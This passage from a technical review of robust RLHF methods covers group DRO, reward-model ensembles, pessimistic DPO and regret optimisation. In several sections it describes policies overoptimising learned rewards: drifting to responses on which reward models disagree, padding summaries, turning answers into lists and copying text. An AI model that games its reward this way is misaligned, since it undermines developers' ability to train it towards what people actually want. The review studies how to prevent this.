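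An appendix repeats the tests with the same features for both groups, so that the groups disagree and the policy cannot tell them apart. GR-DPO still had the lowest worst-group reward error when the groups differed in difficulty. GR-IPO reduced the worst validation loss but chose worse actions for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem in large networks, but here it occurred with only four coefficients.

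### Opinions from five countries

For the test on real data, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. They took 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. The model was Gemma-2B. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country, and the answer was a single letter.

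They first fine-tuned the model for one epoch on each country's most popular option. Then they ran IPO or GR-IPO on pairs in which the most popular option beat another chosen at random. Training therefore treats a question that splits a country 51 to 49 the same as one that splits it 95 to 5. The method protects countries but not people within them who hold unusual views.

Over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than IPO, and its losses were more even across countries. The results are again shown as plots, so it is hard to tell how large the gain was or whether the average changed. The weights rose for groups 2 and 5, where the model's predictions were already the worst before this stage, and fell for the other three.

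If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, and Egypt has nearly as much as Nigeria. Weighting countries by the inverse of the amount of data they have would have reduced Japan's weight, so the adaptive weights reflected something that a correction for size would have missed, though this test had no importance-sampling baseline to confirm it.

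Two other details complicate the comparison. The learning rate fell whenever a validation loss stopped improving, but IPO used the average loss and GR-IPO used the worst-group loss, so part of the worst-group gain may come from this schedule. The test sets were also small. Each held 10% of the data, which is about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. An accuracy near 50% on 31 questions has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and running more seeds on the same questions does not reduce it.

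Ramesh and colleagues concede that their method has no significant advantage over ordinary DPO or IPO when the groups are balanced and similarly difficult. Their argument about prompts that name the group suggests that a larger model that can answer for five countries separately, with enough data and training for each, should also gain little from the worst-case objective.

### Sorting prompts by how often the model solves them

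Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, train models to solve mathematics problems and group the problems by how often the current model gets them right. A problem can therefore change groups during training, whereas a survey respondent's country stays fixed. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The baseline is ordinary GRPO, with four responses to each of 256 prompts per step.

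The training program groups prompts by pass@8, which is 1 if at least one of eight sampled responses is correct and 0 otherwise. It averages pass@8 over the recent visits to each prompt and sorts the prompts into ten bins of width 0.1. A prompt changes bins only when its average crosses the boundary by some margin, so that it doesn't keep switching between neighbouring bins. No one has to label the problems by difficulty, and a problem that is hard for a small model can be in an easy bin for a larger one.

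Pass@8 separates hard problems more finely than easy ones. A problem the model solves on 1.3% of attempts has a pass@8 of 0.1, and one it solves on 25% has a pass@8 of 0.9. The top bin therefore mixes problems the model solves a quarter of the time with problems it always solves. The bins are also coarse early in training, because the first visit to a prompt can only give an average of 0 or 1, and one pass through the roughly 14,100 prompts takes 55 steps.

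Under this definition, bin 0 holds the unsolved problems. Some captions in the paper wrongly describe bin 0 as solved and the top bins as the hardest.

These bins also change what the worst-case objective means. Training can improve the model's predictions for Japan, but it cannot raise the bottom bin's average much above 0.1, because problems leave the bin once the model starts to solve them. Progress appears instead as problems moving between bins. Panaganti and colleagues prove a standard convergence result for fixed bins and convex losses, but they say it is only an idealisation for neural networks.

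### What the two controllers change

Prompt-GDRO, the first of two controllers tested separately, multiplies the GRPO advantages of every response by a weight for the prompt's bin. The weight is $\exp(0.65\,S_b)$, capped at 15, where $S_b$ is a moving average of the bin's loss in which the newest step counts for 12%. A bin whose $S_b$ is one unit higher gets about twice the weight. Exponential weighting is a soft version of optimizing for the worst bin. In theory, the objective lies within $\log(10)/0.65=3.5$ of the highest bin loss, which is a wide margin when rewards run from −1 to 1.

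It is less clear that $S_b$ measures difficulty. The loss is the negative of the GRPO objective plus a small KL term. GRPO's advantages average zero over the responses to a prompt, so the first part of the loss is zero for both solved and unsolved prompts until the policy moves away from the one that sampled the responses. The training program also divides each bin's mean loss by the bin's share of the batch, to stop common bins from outweighing rare ones. But a bin's mean loss is already independent of its size, so this division favours bins simply for being rare.

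Early in training, the weights favour bins with a higher pass@8 than most of the data. This gap closes as the model improves, and for the largest model it reverses slightly. Panaganti and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum that leads the model towards the problems it is ready to learn. But weights based only on rarity would look much the same, since the high bins are rare at first and the low bins are rare at the end. In their summary plot, the weight is concentrated on bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 0.6 and 0.9. These problems are of middling difficulty, so the method is not training on the worst group, if "worst" means the group the model solves least often.

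The second controller, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of responses per prompt. Each bin gets between 2 and 12 responses per prompt, with an average of 4, so total sampling matches the baseline. A penalty per response rises when the average exceeds 4 and falls when it drops below 4. The controller chooses the allocation with the highest utility, so it shares the policy's objective, although Panaganti and colleagues call it an adversary too.

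The theory behind it is a standard result about sampling. If $v_b$ is the variance of the gradient from a single response in bin $b$, the total variance is lowest when the number of responses $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For two equally common bins with variances of 9 and 1, using 6 and 2 responses instead of 4 each reduces the total variance by 20%. In the experiments, the estimated standard error was 37%, 23% and 33% lower than with uniform sampling for the three model sizes. The controller optimises the training loss rather than this variance, so the square-root rule explains why it might work but doesn't describe exactly what it does.

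Two of the paper's claims about this allocation cannot be right. With a maximum of 12 responses per prompt and an average of 4, no prompt can get more than three times as many responses as it would under uniform allocation, yet the paper reports up to ten times as many. It also states that at one point 80% of the computing budget went to bins with under 20% of the data, but the same limits allow at most 60%.

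### Gains, and what happens to easy prompts

The models were Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Panaganti and colleagues tested them on five sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of science questions. The first three numerical columns below give the percentage of correct responses, and the mean is over all six benchmarks:

| Model | Method | MATH 500 | AIME | Mean of six | pass@8 |
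|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO | 50.6 | 5.4 | 25.8 | 50.7 |
| 1.7B | Prompt-GDRO | 63.2 | 6.9 | 29.7 | 55.7 |
| 1.7B | Rollout-GDRO | 64.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 56.1 |
| 4B | GRPO | 72.1 | 11.3 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| 4B | Prompt-GDRO | 75.8 | 12.9 | 43.6 | 63.7 |
| 4B | Rollout-GDRO | 75.2 | 14.0 | 43.5 | 62.3 |
| 8B | GRPO | 73.5 | 14.4 | 43.6 | 62.0 |
| 8B | Prompt-GDRO | 76.2 | 16.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
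| 8B | Rollout-GDRO | 77.9 | 15.6 | 46.1 | 67.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 9% to 13% in pass@8 are relative to the baseline, and equal 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. They come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs. Plain GRPO is the only baseline, so the table does not show whether adversarial weights work better than other rules that give less weight to solved problems.

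Average accuracy rose with the robust objective, although such objectives can lower it for image classifiers. Neither controller reduced accuracy on any of the six benchmarks at any model size, and the smallest model gained most on MATH 500, the easiest of the mathematics sets for all three models. There is therefore no sign that accuracy fell on easy problems overall, but Panaganti and colleagues do not report accuracy on the easiest problems separately.

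The loss is probably small. When all four responses to a prompt are correct, their advantages are zero, so ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them either. If the model starts to forget how to solve a problem, the problem drops into a lower bin after the next few visits. This may take longer with Rollout-GDRO, which can give solved problems as few as two responses. A problem produces a gradient only when it gets both right and wrong responses. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, the chance of this is 34% with four responses and 18% with two.

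Only one experiment measures the worst group directly. On the MATH dataset, ordinary GRPO solved 33.9% of the problems in its worst group at the first attempt. A simpler form of group DRO reached 37.7%, and Prompt-GDRO reached 39.6%. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for Prompt-GDRO. These results don't include average accuracy, so it is unknown whether accuracy fell in the other groups.

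### Problems that are unsolvable or mislabelled

A low pass@8 doesn't distinguish problems the model could learn to solve with more practice from problems that are far beyond it or have wrong answers in the dataset. An adversary that always favoured the bottom bin would end up putting most of its weight on problems the model can't learn from.

Unsolvable problems do limited harm under Prompt-GDRO. If all four responses fail, every advantage is zero, so multiplying it by 15 has no effect. For the same reason, reweighting can't help with a hard but solvable problem unless at least one response is correct. Sampling more responses makes that more likely. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct response is 4% with four responses and 11% with twelve. Rollout-GDRO is therefore better suited to such problems, though any extra responses it gives to unsolvable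 ones are wasted.

Wrong answer keys are more dangerous. If one response in four matches the wrong key, it gets an advantage of +1.73, while the other three get −0.58 each, including any that were correct. The bin's weight then multiplies all four advantages. The cap limits the damage, and since the weight belongs to a whole bin, one bad problem cannot raise its own weight very far. The moving averages and the margin between bins protect only against temporary noise, but a wrong key stays wrong at every visit. Panaganti and colleagues name reward noise as an open problem and suggest sorting prompts by confidence bounds on pass@8, but they did not test the method on mislabelled data. A confidence bound would not help much either, since it gets narrower with every visit whether or not the key is correct.

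This dataset may contain few such problems. About 45% of the prompts were still in bin 0 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model at step 605, but bin 0 was almost empty for the 8-billion-parameter model by step 430. Most of the problems the small model failed were therefore solvable. Some of the larger model's successes could come from learning wrong answer keys after seeing the same problems several times, but probably not many. On a dataset with less reliable answers, bin 0 would hold a larger share of bad problems, and the weighting method would have to distinguish them from hard ones.

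## The lowest score in an ensemble of reward models

A learned reward model can mislead training just as a wrong answer key does. Developers fit it to a limited set of comparisons, some of them mislabelled, and the policy later produces responses unlike any in that set. One remedy is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that their scores may be wrong. The components $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are then $K$ estimates of one true reward $r^*$, rather than rewards for conflicting aims or people. If every estimate were exact, the minimum and the mean would be identical, so the only reason to prefer the minimum is that some estimates may be too high.

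Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which they describe as the first study of using ensembles to reduce overoptimisation in language models.

### Mean, minimum and uncertainty penalty

They trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer, which turns the network's output into a single number. They did not give each model its own share of the data, because models trained on less data were less accurate. They then compared three ways of scoring a response:

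$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac1K\sum_{k}r_k,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_k r_k,\qquad r_{\text{UWO}}=r_{\text{mean}}-c\cdot\frac1K\sum_k\big(r_k-r_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

They call the second rule worst-case optimisation (WCO) and the third uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO). UWO subtracts the variance of the estimates, multiplied by a coefficient $c$. All three rules score each response separately, so WCO maximises the expected minimum.

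*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) later showed that the three rules are all cases of the soft minimum from the first section, applied to estimates of one reward. The mean and the minimum are its two extremes. If the uncertainty about the reward is Gaussian, the soft minimum is exactly UWO with $c=\kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is its sharpness. The value $c=0.5$, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, therefore corresponds to $\kappa=1$.

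### When the lowest estimate is safe

Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. It need not be the same member for every response. Suppose that $r_{\min}\le r^*$ for all responses, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the expected minimum, leaving aside the KL penalty. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

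$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r_{\min}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_{\min}]\;=\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*-r_{\min}].$$

So $\hat\pi$ can fall short of $\pi$ only by as much as the minimum underestimates the responses that $\pi$ gives. Underestimating bad responses does no harm. The inequality gives a lower bound on the true reward, which is a weaker claim than Coste and colleagues make. The true reward could still fall during training, for instance from 1.0 to 0.6, while the minimum rises from 0 to 0.5.

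An example with three reward models shows one case where the condition holds and one where it fails:

| Response | True reward | Estimates | Mean | Minimum | UWO, $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.0 | 4.0, 0.1, −0.2 | 1.30 | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Padded answer | 0.2 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.60 |

If the policy can give only the careful or the off-topic answer, the mean ranks the off-topic one higher because the first model badly overestimates it. The minimum and UWO both rank the careful answer higher. But all three models give high scores to padding, so once the padded answer is available, every rule ranks it first. The models' scores for it barely differ, so UWO subtracts almost nothing.

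UWO's score for the off-topic answer is lower than any of the three estimates. The soft minimum at $\kappa=1$ would give it 0.34, so the Gaussian formula subtracts too much when one estimate is an outlier. UWO also falls when an estimate more than $1/(2c)$ above the mean rises further. This is acceptable in an ensemble, where an extreme estimate is more likely to be an error than a sign of quality, but it would be a defect if the components were separate aims.

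Independent errors do not guarantee the condition either. If each of five models independently overestimated a response with probability one half, all five would overestimate about one response in 32. That is about 390 of 12,500 sampled responses, and optimisation favours them. The damage is limited because the lowest of the five overestimates is usually small, but it can be large when the models share errors.

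### The 2023 experiments

To measure overoptimisation, Coste and colleagues needed a true reward, so they used a synthetic design by Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model takes the place of people. This gold reward model had 7 billion parameters. It labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The full dataset had 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

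They optimised it with best-of-$n$ sampling and with PPO. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's parameters. They took $n$ up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps, with KL coefficients from zero upwards.

In best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble rules ended with gold rewards up to about 30% higher than the average single model's without label noise, and up to about 75% higher with it. Of the three, only the mean overoptimised on the noisy data. Percentages of a reward depend on where its zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With the 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, the mean's final responses beat those of the single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for UWO. These rates are nearly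 equal, so most of the benefit came from averaging several models and very little from pessimism.

The choice of rule made more difference with PPO, which moves the policy much further from its starting point. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with single models, the minimum 57.9% and UWO 59.0%. With the largest, the mean won 56.2% and UWO 63.1%. These figures vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which of the five single models is the opponent, so they show that the mean did worse than the two conservative rules but not which conservative rule is better. The minimum is easier to use because it has no coefficient to tune, although UWO worked about equally well for most reasonable values of $c$.

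Neither conservative rule eliminated overoptimisation in PPO on its own, but both did when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce the gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when PPO maximised the mean, but rose by only about 20% under UWO with $c=0.1$. This shows that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting the reward models by drifting towards responses on which they disagreed. Validation loss did not predict which models were vulnerable, so using it to choose a single model in advance would not have solved the problem. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

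The synthetic noise probably made the ensemble look better than it would with human labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors had no consistent direction. If annotators systematically prefer longer answers, every model in the ensemble will learn that preference.

### Errors that every member shares

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could therefore compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members all came from the same run, as in Coste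 and colleagues' work.

The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, the 25 largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more under optimisation. When one of these models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the average reward rose by 2.21 when scored by that model, by 1.96 when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. Checking with a model from the same pretraining run therefore exposes only about half as much overestimation as checking with one from a different run.

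Comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each model's rewards for a prompt, as they do for groups of people, and this constant can distort the minimum. If one model scores every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, it almost always supplies the minimum, and the other models have little effect. The mean still ranks the responses the same way, because the offset shifts them all equally. To reduce such offsets, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls all the models towards the same zero point.

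They compared four rules in ensembles of five differently pretrained reward models. With each rule, they selected the best of 64 responses for TL;DR and the best of 32 for Helpfulness, a dialogue task. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the original policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

| Rule | TL;DR, 220M | TL;DR, 3B | Helpfulness, 220M | Helpfulness, 3B |
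|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |

Using the minimum score in the ensemble beat using a single reward model in every setting, but it beat using the mean only with the smallest models on TL;DR. Whether the ensemble's members shared the same pretraining mattered more than whether their scores were combined conservatively. With the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, the mean of an ensemble with shared pretraining had a win rate of 87.3%, lower than the minimum of an ensemble whose members were pretrained differently.

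Eisenstein and colleagues report PPO results for the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but not for the minimum. Subtracting the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement, did not help consistently. On Helpfulness, with the smallest models and the weakest KL penalty tried at that size, the gold reward was −0.35 for a single model, 1.22 for the mean and 0.64 for the mean minus the standard deviation. Doubling the KL penalty raised these to 1.03, 1.75 and 1.70, so even the ensembles of differently pretrained models had overoptimised at the weaker penalty.

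They then looked for specific failures and found five that no ensemble prevented. On Helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. People slightly prefer longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference far beyond the lengths in its training data. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be high near the boundary between good and bad training examples and too low far from those examples, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

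Using more varied members solves the problem only partly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that different seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors on the responses that optimisation reaches. A developer who wants to know whether an ensemble is diverse should therefore measure disagreement on the optimised policy's responses, because disagreement on the original test set is weak evidence of that diversity.

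### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take five times the memory of one, and pretraining each model separately takes far more compute. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead gives one network three final layers and uses the lowest of their outputs as the reward. The experiments used a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy reward model, a policy of the same size and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the shared network reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models, with one epoch of reward training compared with their three.

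The three outputs rely on the same internal features, so they should share even more errors than Coste and colleagues' models. The experiment could not have shown this, because the comparison was with another ensemble that had the same pretraining. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members partly because they understood earlier work to show no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between three and four members, and little improvement beyond four.

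An intermediate option uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen network. Each member then has its own final layer and slightly modified internal features. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), a direct comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of final layers.

### A pessimistic ensemble inside DPO

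DPO has no separate reward model to duplicate, but every policy trained with it implies a reward. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, used this to build the minimum into DPO. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains one LoRA adapter on each. A small shift in the DPO loss makes each adapter's estimates of reward differences more cautious. The worst-case reward is

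$$r^-(x,y)=\beta\min_{\ell}\Big[\log\frac{\tilde\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\zeta_\ell(x)\Big],$$

where $\tilde\pi_\ell$ is the policy with adapter $\ell$. The offset $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is the average of the same log-ratio over responses to $x$ in the other subsets, and it gives the members a common zero point. Substituting $r^-$ into the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

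$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_\ell\;\tilde\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

A response is therefore likely only if every member gives it a high probability. Suppose two members give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), with offsets of zero. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14.

The guarantee applies when the sets of prompts $\mathcal X$ and responses $\mathcal A$ are small enough to list. It compares PEPO with any chosen policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall in KL-penalised true reward is at most of order

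$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*e^{R_{\max}}|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},\qquad C^*=\mathbb E_x\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$, the largest possible reward. $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ the unknown distribution that produced the responses. $C^*$ is small if the data often contain the responses that $\pi^*$ gives. For ordinary DPO the corresponding coefficient is the largest value of this sum over all policies, including bad ones. In one of Barla and colleagues' tests, the data contained three actions with frequencies of 4%, 93% and 3%, the second being the best. $C^*$ for always choosing the best action is 1.08, whereas the coefficient for DPO is 33. The reason is the same as in the inequality for $r_{\min}$: if the estimates are pessimistic everywhere, they only have to be accurate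 on the responses of the policy one wants to match.

The theorem requires $L\ge\frac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ members for the estimates to be pessimistic with the required probability. One prompt with 20 possible responses requires 32 members for 95% confidence. Barla and colleagues tested a problem of this size and found that three members worked best, because adding members leaves less data for each. A language model has far more possible responses, so the theorem explains the method but does not guarantee pessimistic estimates from the ensembles of two to four members that they trained.

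Sampling from $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is also slow. The exact method samples a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the others. As the adapters trained longer, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and evaluating the 8-billion-parameter model took about 80 hours on one GPU. For the main tests, Barla and colleagues used a faster version that takes the minimum at each token and rescales, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours.

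The experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, and measured win rates against the starting model on 805 prompts, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off, with ensembles of two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama-3.1-8B. PEPO also beat two earlier pessimistic variants of DPO whose guarantees depend on knowing $\pi_{\text{data}}$. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 87.2% on Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for $\chi^2$PO, the better of the two variants. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, and all runs used one seed.

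Two details make it hard to credit the minimum with these gains. First, each adapter sees only a fraction $1/L$ of the data, so with the same batch size it takes $1/L$ as many training steps per epoch as DPO, and some of the stability may come from this shorter training. Second, the highest win rate in a comparison of sampling methods came from a rule that replaces the minimum with the mean probability minus 0.1 standard deviations. The theory requires a coefficient of $\sqrt{L-1}$, or 1.41 for three members, so a coefficient of 0.1 makes the rule close to a plain average.

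### Stronger reward models

There is little evidence on whether the minimum still helps as reward models improve. In Eisenstein and colleagues' TL;DR results, the minimum beat the mean by 0.6 points with 220-million-parameter models but trailed it by 1.7 points with 3-billion-parameter ones. A plausible reason is that larger models make fewer of the isolated errors that the minimum removes, so taking the minimum mostly discards information. In Coste and colleagues' PPO results, UWO's lead over the mean declined less, from 8.2 points with the smallest models to 6.9 with the largest, but even the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters.

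More recent work uses ensembles mainly as a baseline. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained five proxy reward models and tested all three rules, but its main comparison includes only the mean and UWO. The paper rescales each model's rewards using a running mean and standard deviation before combining them, which corrects differences in overall scale but not offsets that vary by prompt.

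*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026 and notes that many alternatives disappear after one generation of models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) suggests that the penalty is not always necessary. It fine-tunes a single reward model to be pessimistic, and PPO on that reward produced a better policy without a KL penalty than with one. Coste and colleagues' ensembles still needed a small KL penalty.

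## The worst reward function near the learned one

An ensemble gives the adversary a few reward models to choose from. With a single learned reward model, developers can instead let the adversary pick any reward function within a set distance of it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that maximising the worst-case value, which is the policy's expected reward under the adversary's choice, is too pessimistic. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's under the reward function the adversary picks. They call this distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO).

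### From a Wasserstein ball to one reward vector

Fix a prompt $x$ and number its possible responses from 1 to $n$. The learned reward model scores them $\hat r=(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_n)$. Users may value the same response differently, so Wang, Liu and Blanchet describe the true reward by a distribution $P$ over reward functions. Their ambiguity set contains every $P$ whose Wasserstein distance from the learned reward is at most $\delta$ at every prompt. The cost of moving probability from one reward vector to another is the $\ell_p$ distance between the two. Because the starting distribution puts all its probability on $\hat r$, the condition reduces to

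$$\Big(\mathbb E_{R\sim P}\,\|R(x)-\hat r(x)\|_p^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}\le\delta ,$$

where $q\ge1$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance.

The adversary's choice of a distribution $P$ comes down to choosing one reward vector near the learned one, $\hat r$. A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, so $P$ matters only through its mean, $s$. The distance from $s$ to $\hat r$ is at most the average distance under $P$, which is at most $\delta$, so $\|s-\hat r\|_p\le\delta$. The adversary can reach any $s$ in that ball by putting all the probability on it. Disagreement between users therefore doesn't affect the worst case, because users with sharply different rewards count the same as users who all share the mean reward.

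The algorithm uses $p=1$, so $\delta$ limits the total change in reward, added up over all responses: $\sum_i|s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta$.

### Worst-case value against worst-case regret

To minimise the policy's value, the adversary spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of the most probable response, where each unit does the most damage. The worst-case value is therefore

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i .$$

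For regret, suppose that response $i$ is the best one under the adversary's rewards. Raising its reward by one unit adds $1-\pi_i$ to the regret, since the best policy gains 1 and the current policy gains $\pi_i$. Lowering the reward of another response $j$ by one unit adds only $\pi_j$, which is at most $1-\pi_i$ because the probabilities sum to one. The adversary therefore does best by raising a single response by the full $\delta$, and the worst-case regret is

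$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j .$$

It picks the response with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, which is one that scores well but that the policy rarely gives.

Suppose the learned rewards are (1.0, 0.8, 0) and the budget is 0.5:

| Policy | Expected learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), best on the learned reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
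| (0.5, 0.5, 0), best on worst-case value | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0), best on worst-case regret | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The best policy for worst-case value splits its probability equally between the top two responses, regardless of which ranks first. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that there is always an optimal policy for worst-case value that spreads its probability evenly over some number of the top responses. In this example, the policy for worst-case value jumps from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) as the budget passes 0.2, the gap between the top two rewards. The regret policy also starts to hedge at 0.2, but gradually, giving the second response only 2.4% of its probability at a budget of 0.21.

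Maximizing worst-case value works much worse when there are many bad responses. Suppose one response has a learned reward of 1 and ten have a reward of 0. At any budget above 1, the policy with the highest worst-case value is uniform over all eleven, so it gives the good response 9% of the time. The regret policy always gives the good response until the budget exceeds 10. This problem is extreme for language models, because nearly all possible strings are bad responses.

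The choice of distance also matters. If the adversary could change every reward by up to $\delta$ (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), it would lower them all by $\delta$. Every policy's worst-case value would fall by the same amount, so the objective would pick the same policy as ordinary training. Minimizing worst-case regret would still hedge, exactly as it does under the $\ell_1$ distance with a budget of $2\delta$.

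Wang, Liu and Blanchet also prove that the regret policy has at least as high a true reward as the worst-case-value policy whenever the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the learned one. But hedging is unnecessary in that case, because the greedy policy, which always gives the top-ranked response, does better than either. The regret policy hedges less than the worst-case-value policy, so it loses less when the learned ranking is right and gains less when it is wrong. If the true rewards in the example were (0.8, 1.0, 0), which is within the budget, the worst-case-value policy would get 0.90, the regret policy 0.86 and the greedy policy 0.80.

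A second comparison doesn't assume a correct ranking. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses used to train the reward model. The bound for worst-case value depends on the highest ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\pi$ is the policy one wants to match. The bound for regret replaces $\pi(y)$ with the difference between $\pi$ and a plausible rival policy at $y$, so any probability they share cancels. If the two policies have little in common, the ratio for regret can be larger, so regret doesn't always have the better guarantee.

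### The water-filling solution

Call $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ the level of response $i$. The adversary attacks the response with the highest level, and giving that response more probability lowers its level. To minimise regret, the policy brings the highest levels down to a common threshold $t^*$. With the responses sorted from best to worst, the solution is

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(0,\hat r_i-t^*)}{\delta}\quad\text{for } i\ge2,\qquad \pi_1=1-\sum_{i\ge2}\pi_i .$$

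Two conditions set the threshold. First, the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so $t^*$ can't go below the $t_0$ that solves $\sum_i\max(0,\hat r_i-t_0)=\delta$. Second, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while $\sum_i(\hat r_1-\hat r_i)$, the sum of the gaps between the best response and each response above the threshold, is at most $\delta$. Lowering it by one unit moves $1/\delta$ of probability to each lower-ranked response above the threshold, which reduces the expected learned reward in proportion to that response's gap.

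In the example, $(1.0-t_0)+(0.8-t_0)=0.5$ gives $t_0=0.65$. The gaps sum to 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so $t^*=0.65$. The second response gets $0.15/0.5=0.3$ and the first gets the remaining 0.7.

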